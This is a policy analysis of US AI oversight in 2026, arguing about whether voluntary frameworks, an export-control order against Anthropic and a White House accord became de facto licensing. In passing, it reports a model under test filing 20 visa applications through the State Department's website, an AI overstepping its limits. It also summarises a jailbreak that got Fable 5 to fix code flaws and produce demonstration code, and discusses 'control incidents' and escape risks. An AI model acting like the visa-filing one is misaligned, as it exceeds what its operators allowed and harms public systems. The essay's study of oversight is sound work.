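A developer may follow official advice because it agrees, or because it fears what officials will do if it refuses. Outsiders usually see only that it complied. If fear explains the compliance, a monitoring regime has in effect become a licensing regime. In 2026 the US government set up two arrangements with AI companies and called both voluntary. Ten days after ordering the first, the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models.

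### An order that ruled out licensing

In May, the Trump administration scrapped a draft order that proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*. On 2 June, the president instead signed Executive Order 14409, which gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

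Under the framework, a developer could ask whether a model it was building counted as a "covered frontier model", meaning one whose cyberattack capabilities passed a threshold. The director of the NSA would decide, using classified tests. The developer could then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" that would receive it early to strengthen their defences.

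The 30 days in the order come before the developer gives the model to other trusted partners, though news reports often described them as a period before public release. The order does not limit how long the model may stay with those partners, so a company could give the government the full 30 days and still be asked to delay public release.

The order also set up part of a warning system. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 30 days to form a clearinghouse that would find and confirm software flaws and coordinate repairs. AI companies and infrastructure operators would take part voluntarily.

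The order's section on frontier models ends by stating that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This disclaimer covers only what agencies do under that section. Elsewhere the order preserves every power that agencies already had by law, and it gives nobody a right to enforce its terms in court. An agency with an existing power over AI models could therefore use it without breaking the order.

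### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. A person close to the company told the Miami Herald that the government had tested the model and approved its release. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that US officials, AISI and others had together spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the model's safeguards, and that none had found a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets round the safeguards for a wide range of dangerous tasks.

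On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to Fable 5 or a related model, Mythos 5. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The company concluded that it could comply only by switching off both models for everyone.

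Lutnick relied on two existing powers, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and export regulations let the Commerce Department tell a particular company that it needs a licence for particular exports. It is unclear whether either power covers an AI model that stays on American servers. According to the Harvard Law Review, it is unsettled whether a company "exports" anything when a foreigner sends its model a prompt and gets a reply.

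The letter did not explain the danger. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) recounts that Amazon security researchers had reportedly found a jailbreak, and that Amazon's chief executive had told the Treasury Secretary about it. The order followed within about a day. Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which consisted of asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same without a jailbreak. According to a Reuters report by Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, in one case the technique also got Fable 5 to generate demonstration code. The government has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't judge whether Anthropic played down the problem.

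On 18 June, members of the House of Representatives asked the Commerce Department for the legal basis for its export controls, and whether it had consulted other agencies and notified the public, as they believed the 2018 act required (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued five days later. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July, after the controls had ended, that other agencies had not conducted a review and that the law did not require one.

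Commerce eased the controls on 26 June by letting a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*). It removed the remaining controls on 30 June. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable 5 had "alignment" with American interests.

In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, DW reported. It also agreed to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and "future models", and to report malicious activity. Thomas and colleagues quote Lutnick as reserving the right to require a licence again "should circumstances change" or if Anthropic broke its commitments. Anthropic's cooperation with monitoring was therefore no longer voluntary in the ordinary sense, because it risked losing its foreign customers if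 it stopped.

### OpenAI agrees to wait

On 26 June, the day Commerce partly reopened access to Mythos 5, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. It had shown the government its plans and the model's capabilities beforehand, and officials had asked it to start with a limited release. Sam Altman called this "bad news", since the company had planned to open the model to everyone. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress gives this account in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

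No known law required OpenAI to wait those 12 days. The framework did not exist yet, since agencies had until 1 August to design it.

Officials discussed the finished framework with leading AI companies at the White House on 4 August. They had no plan to publish it, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026). Nolan reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) that smaller developers were unhappy about the secrecy. Without knowing the terms, a small company could not tell whether its next model would fall under them.

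The framework was still secret in mid-October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed details that outsiders did not know, such as which models the framework covered and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Britain's AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before the model launched in November, so the framework probably did not prevent sharing with Britain.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

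The second arrangement began on 29 September, when President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is his preferred term for AI in general). *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Amazon, whose researchers had prompted the June order, did not sign.

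*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The agreement also covered protections against AI systems accessing places they should not, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "police yourselves". But the White House was already considering whether to make the accord binding regulation, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

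A new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, would oversee the work. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office; and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research.

Reporting to the task force soon began to sound less voluntary. On 9 October Anthropic told it that a model under test had filed 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. The department had processed none of them. The task force's leaders replied that AI companies "must immediately disclose" such incidents and repair any harm, and that this was "not optional". Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) note in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that the statement named no penalty or means of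 enforcement. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, describes the statement as a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI companies.

The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force asked the president's science advisers to assess risks to computer networks and infrastructure, risks from biology and other dual-use applications, and risks from models that escape control. Michael would build a channel for laboratories to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, and that Trump had called the accord "morally binding".

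A day later NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary practices for handling incidents. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains that they define a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent, without instructions, does something significant that undermines its operator's safeguards, even if nobody outside the company is harmed. The practices also cover near misses and call for records that nobody can alter without detection. The visa applications would probably qualify, though they fall well short of the catastrophic harm that triggers most reports under California's law.

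These statements had not yet created a working duty to report. As of 30 November, companies still decided what, when and how to disclose, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026).

On 3 December the six companies agreed to dates for the accord's commitments. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| What each company will have | By when |
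|---|---|
| Its own staff team watching over the safety of its models | End of December 2026 |
| An auditor from outside the company | End of December 2026 |
| A public plan, with dates, for technical safety controls | End of December 2026 |
| Basic in-house standards for those controls | End of January 2027 |
| A compliance review by independent board members (a goal only) | End of January 2027 |

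The companies agreed to a deadline for hiring auditors but not for finishing the audits. The list also includes no promise to share the audit findings with the government. Unless the companies share them, they will learn more about their own models from the audits than the government will.

### What binds the companies

| Measure | Legal force for companies | Stated penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary framework under Executive Order 14409 | None, under the order's text | None in the order |
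| Commerce letter, 12 June | Binding on Anthropic | Criminal and civil penalties |
| Terms for lifting the controls, 30 June | Conditions that Anthropic accepted | A renewed licence requirement |
| Request to limit GPT-5.6 | None known | None |
| Accord of 29 September and its deadlines | None | None |
| Demand for incident notices, 9 October | Unclear, since officials cited no law | None |
| Incident practices, 16 October | None | None |

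The task force demanded incident notices from all AI companies, including those that never signed the accord, so the accord can't be the legal basis for the demand. Unless officials identify another legal basis, a company that ignored the demand would not be breaking any federal rule, though it might still have to report incidents under state or European law.

Public promises can have some legal force even when they carry no penalty, because the FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers. If a company advertised that an independent auditor checked its models but had never hired one, the commission might have a case, whatever the accord's status. A company that missed the December deadline and admitted it would face much less legal risk.

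### Was this licensing in practice?

Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress article that several steps together amounted to a licensing system, though no single one created it. The government restricted Anthropic's models, and OpenAI then held back its own at the government's request and launched them publicly after official approval. Conner sees the order against Anthropic as an implicit threat to every developer.

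The June letter was plainly licensing, though it covered only two models from one company. GPT-5.6 is harder to classify. OpenAI could apparently have launched the model legally, so whether its compliance was voluntary depends on what it thought would happen if it refused.

Suppose a 12-day launch delay would cost a company $120 million, and a forced withdrawal like Anthropic's would cost it $1.8 billion, including business from customers who never return. At a 1% chance that refusing to delay leads to a withdrawal, refusal has an expected cost of $18 million, so the company should launch. At 10%, the expected cost is $180 million, so it should wait. The break-even chance is a little under 7%. Before June, a company could reasonably have put the chance below that, because Commerce had never used this power, according to an export-control expert cited by the Miami Herald. Two weeks after the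 letter to Anthropic, it had good reason to put the chance higher. One order can therefore give later requests much of the force of a command, even if no official repeats the threat.

OpenAI may have had other reasons to agree. It wanted good relations with the government, and it may have shared the officials' concern. Altman's "bad news" suggests that the company would not have chosen the delay on its own, but does not show which reason mattered most.

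There is less evidence of licensing after July. The order's text rules out a licensing requirement under the framework. The accord has no penalties, and by late November the task force's strongest statement had done little to change incident reporting. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a report that still called the accord "nonbinding" when the companies agreed to its deadlines. No second order like the one against Anthropic had become public by early December.

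A steady run of releases does not rule out private approval, because outsiders would see the same pattern if developers waited for officials to approve each launch and officials always did. The framework's secrecy makes such a system almost impossible to distinguish from a truly voluntary one. The clearest evidence that the system is voluntary would come from a developer that declined to give officials early access, or launched a covered model against official advice, and suffered no consequences.

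Critics are therefore right that the regime was not voluntary in June and early July, when two companies could not freely offer their newest models. But they have not shown that such restrictions became permanent. Anthropic is a partial exception, because the Commerce Department can require a licence again if the company breaks its commitments, which also cover models it has not yet built.

Rasser instead blames the government's lack of a trusted, standard way to check a security claim about a frontier model, and of any remedy milder than a shutdown. He proposes an agency, created by law, that would review such claims and have new emergency powers suited to AI. Allied countries could recognise one another's reviews. He answers the fear that industry would capture the agency by arguing that the events of June were already close to capture, since an unverified claim from one technology company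 led to the removal of another company's product from the market.

His plan would make restrictions fairer but would not by itself keep the system voluntary, because an agency with good procedures and emergency powers could still make companies afraid to refuse its advice. Rasser does not object to this, and neither does Anthropic, which said in its statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair legal process. Conner also accepts that Congress may need to let the executive restrict models temporarily. The disagreement is mostly about who may use the power and under what limits.

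### What the tests did and did not cause

The order against Anthropic did not depend on CAISI's tests, although sceptics of monitoring had expected official testing to turn into a system of permission. According to Anthropic, the government's tests had gone well, and Amazon had raised the alarm.

Monitoring may have contributed indirectly. Many officials had concluded from the April tests of Claude Mythos Preview that such models were dangerous, and this probably made them quicker to believe a report of a jailbreak. But Anthropic had also announced the model's abilities itself. Compulsion led to more monitoring, because Anthropic had to promise reports and joint protocols in the agreement of 30 June to get its models back.

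The GPT-5.6 launch fits the sceptics' prediction better. OpenAI voluntarily told officials what the model could do, and they responded by asking the company to limit the launch. If OpenAI had told them nothing, they might not have asked in time. But keeping quiet might not have helped OpenAI, because officials had just shown they could also act after a launch.

The government's quarrel with Anthropic is another possible cause. In March the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after Anthropic sought limits on how the military could use its models. Michael had called Amodei "a liar" with "a god-complex". Rasser thinks an objective observer could reasonably suspect personal animosity, though he says his argument does not depend on it.

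Officials sent Anthropic an order but sent OpenAI, a friendlier company, a request over a similar danger. Hostility toward Anthropic could explain the difference, but so could timing. GPT-5.6 was not yet public, so a request was enough to hold it back, while Fable 5 was already in use and any delay left the supposed danger in place. Commerce's records might show which mattered more. If they show that officials tried the same technique on GPT-5.5, found that it worked equally well and still restricted only Anthropic, security alone would not explain their choice.

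The existing emergency powers are the best-supported cause. Without them, Lutnick could only have asked Anthropic to withdraw its models, and OpenAI would have had less to fear two weeks later. So even if a country gives its testing body no power, companies may treat that body's advice as an order because another agency can compel them.

### Keeping advice advisory

A company can treat advice as optional only if it can refuse without expecting punishment. Six safeguards would help, some by making punishment less likely and others by making it easier to predict or challenge. Some of them would have made little difference in June.

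Officials could publish the standard they use to judge whether a model is dangerous, while keeping the test questions secret so that developers can't train models to pass them. A company that doesn't know the standard will tend to agree to whatever officials ask. They might decide, for example, that a jailbreak justifies action only if it lets users do serious harm that they could not do with models already available. NIST, the NSA and CISA have shown that agencies can publish a usable definition by defining a control incident. Under the example standard, officials would have had to compare Fable 5 with GPT-5.5 before acting in June. If Anthropic's account is correct, they would have found no case for the order, and if it is wrong, the company would at least have known what to fix.

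The criteria should also cover the choice of trusted partners. Conner worries that a president could secretly give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and deny it to the other. Published rules would make such favouritism easier to detect.

CAISI and the bureau that administers export controls both belong to the Commerce Department, so the secretary who receives the test results can also restrict the models. A warning body separate from the enforcer could have taken Amazon's report, tried to reproduce the jailbreak, and sent its findings to Anthropic and Commerce at the same time. Lutnick could still have issued the order, but he would have had an independent assessment and would have had to explain himself if he ignored it.

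The Super Intelligence Force moves in the opposite direction. Michael, who is designing the early-warning channel, is a senior official in the department that was fighting Anthropic in court. Ferguson heads an agency that can sue the companies that report. A developer would find it easier to be candid with people who couldn't sue it and whose department hadn't been fighting a developer in court.

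A rule against using companies' own reports to punish them would have improved the terms on which the June order ended. Anthropic promised to tell the government about malicious activity, while Lutnick kept the right to require a licence again if circumstances changed. An honest report of a new attack could count as such a change, so Anthropic had a reason to keep its reports vague. The rule would not have prevented the order itself, because the information behind it came from Amazon.

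The rule would matter even more for the planned warning channel. Hoefer points out that candid incident reports carry the same legal danger as test records. When Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the task force publicly called its model's conduct "fraudulent" the same day. Officials could promise not to base penalties on a prompt and honest report, and still punish concealment and use evidence from elsewhere. They would also need an exception for reports of immediate danger, which might justify restricting a model but should not lead to a fine.

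If Lutnick had been required to state his evidence in writing, Anthropic could have answered it directly or fixed the weakness, instead of guessing at the complaint from conversations. He would also have had to explain why the order also covered Mythos 5, since Anthropic understood the jailbreak to concern Fable 5. Any details that could help an attacker could go in a confidential annex. Written reasons would also help with requests. If OpenAI had been told in writing why the request was made and that it was free to refuse, later companies would know more about what a request meant.

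Anthropic got the restrictions on its models lifted by negotiating with the department that had imposed them, which put it under pressure to accept whatever terms the department offered. Ordinary courts would have been slow, and the 2018 act exempts export-control decisions from much of the usual judicial review. An independent appeals panel with technical staff and security clearances could have decided faster. With a one-week deadline, it would have ruled by 19 June, 11 days before the controls ended. The panel might have upheld the order, but Anthropic would have known that someone outside the department had examined the evidence.

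If the order had been set to expire after 14 days unless officials renewed it with fresh reasons, it would have ended on 26 June, and Fable 5 would have returned only four days sooner. A time limit on the conditions of 30 June would have helped more, because it would have kept them from affecting every future Anthropic model. The task force has a 120-day limit, but it has not said whether its demand for incident notices will end then.

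A right to appeal and written reasons would probably have shortened the shutdown most. Published criteria might have prevented it, but only if Anthropic was right about the jailbreak. A president could adopt several of these safeguards by executive order, but a later order could remove them, and Executive Order 14409 shows that a promise a company cannot enforce gives it little protection. Lasting protection would need a law, whether or not Congress also passes one of the bills that would require approval.

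The safeguards could also slow a government down in a real emergency. If Amazon's researchers had found a universal jailbreak, a week of deliberation would have left a dangerous model open to anyone who learned it. For such emergencies, the law could let officials restrict a model at once, provided they gave written reasons within two days and faced an appeal within the week.
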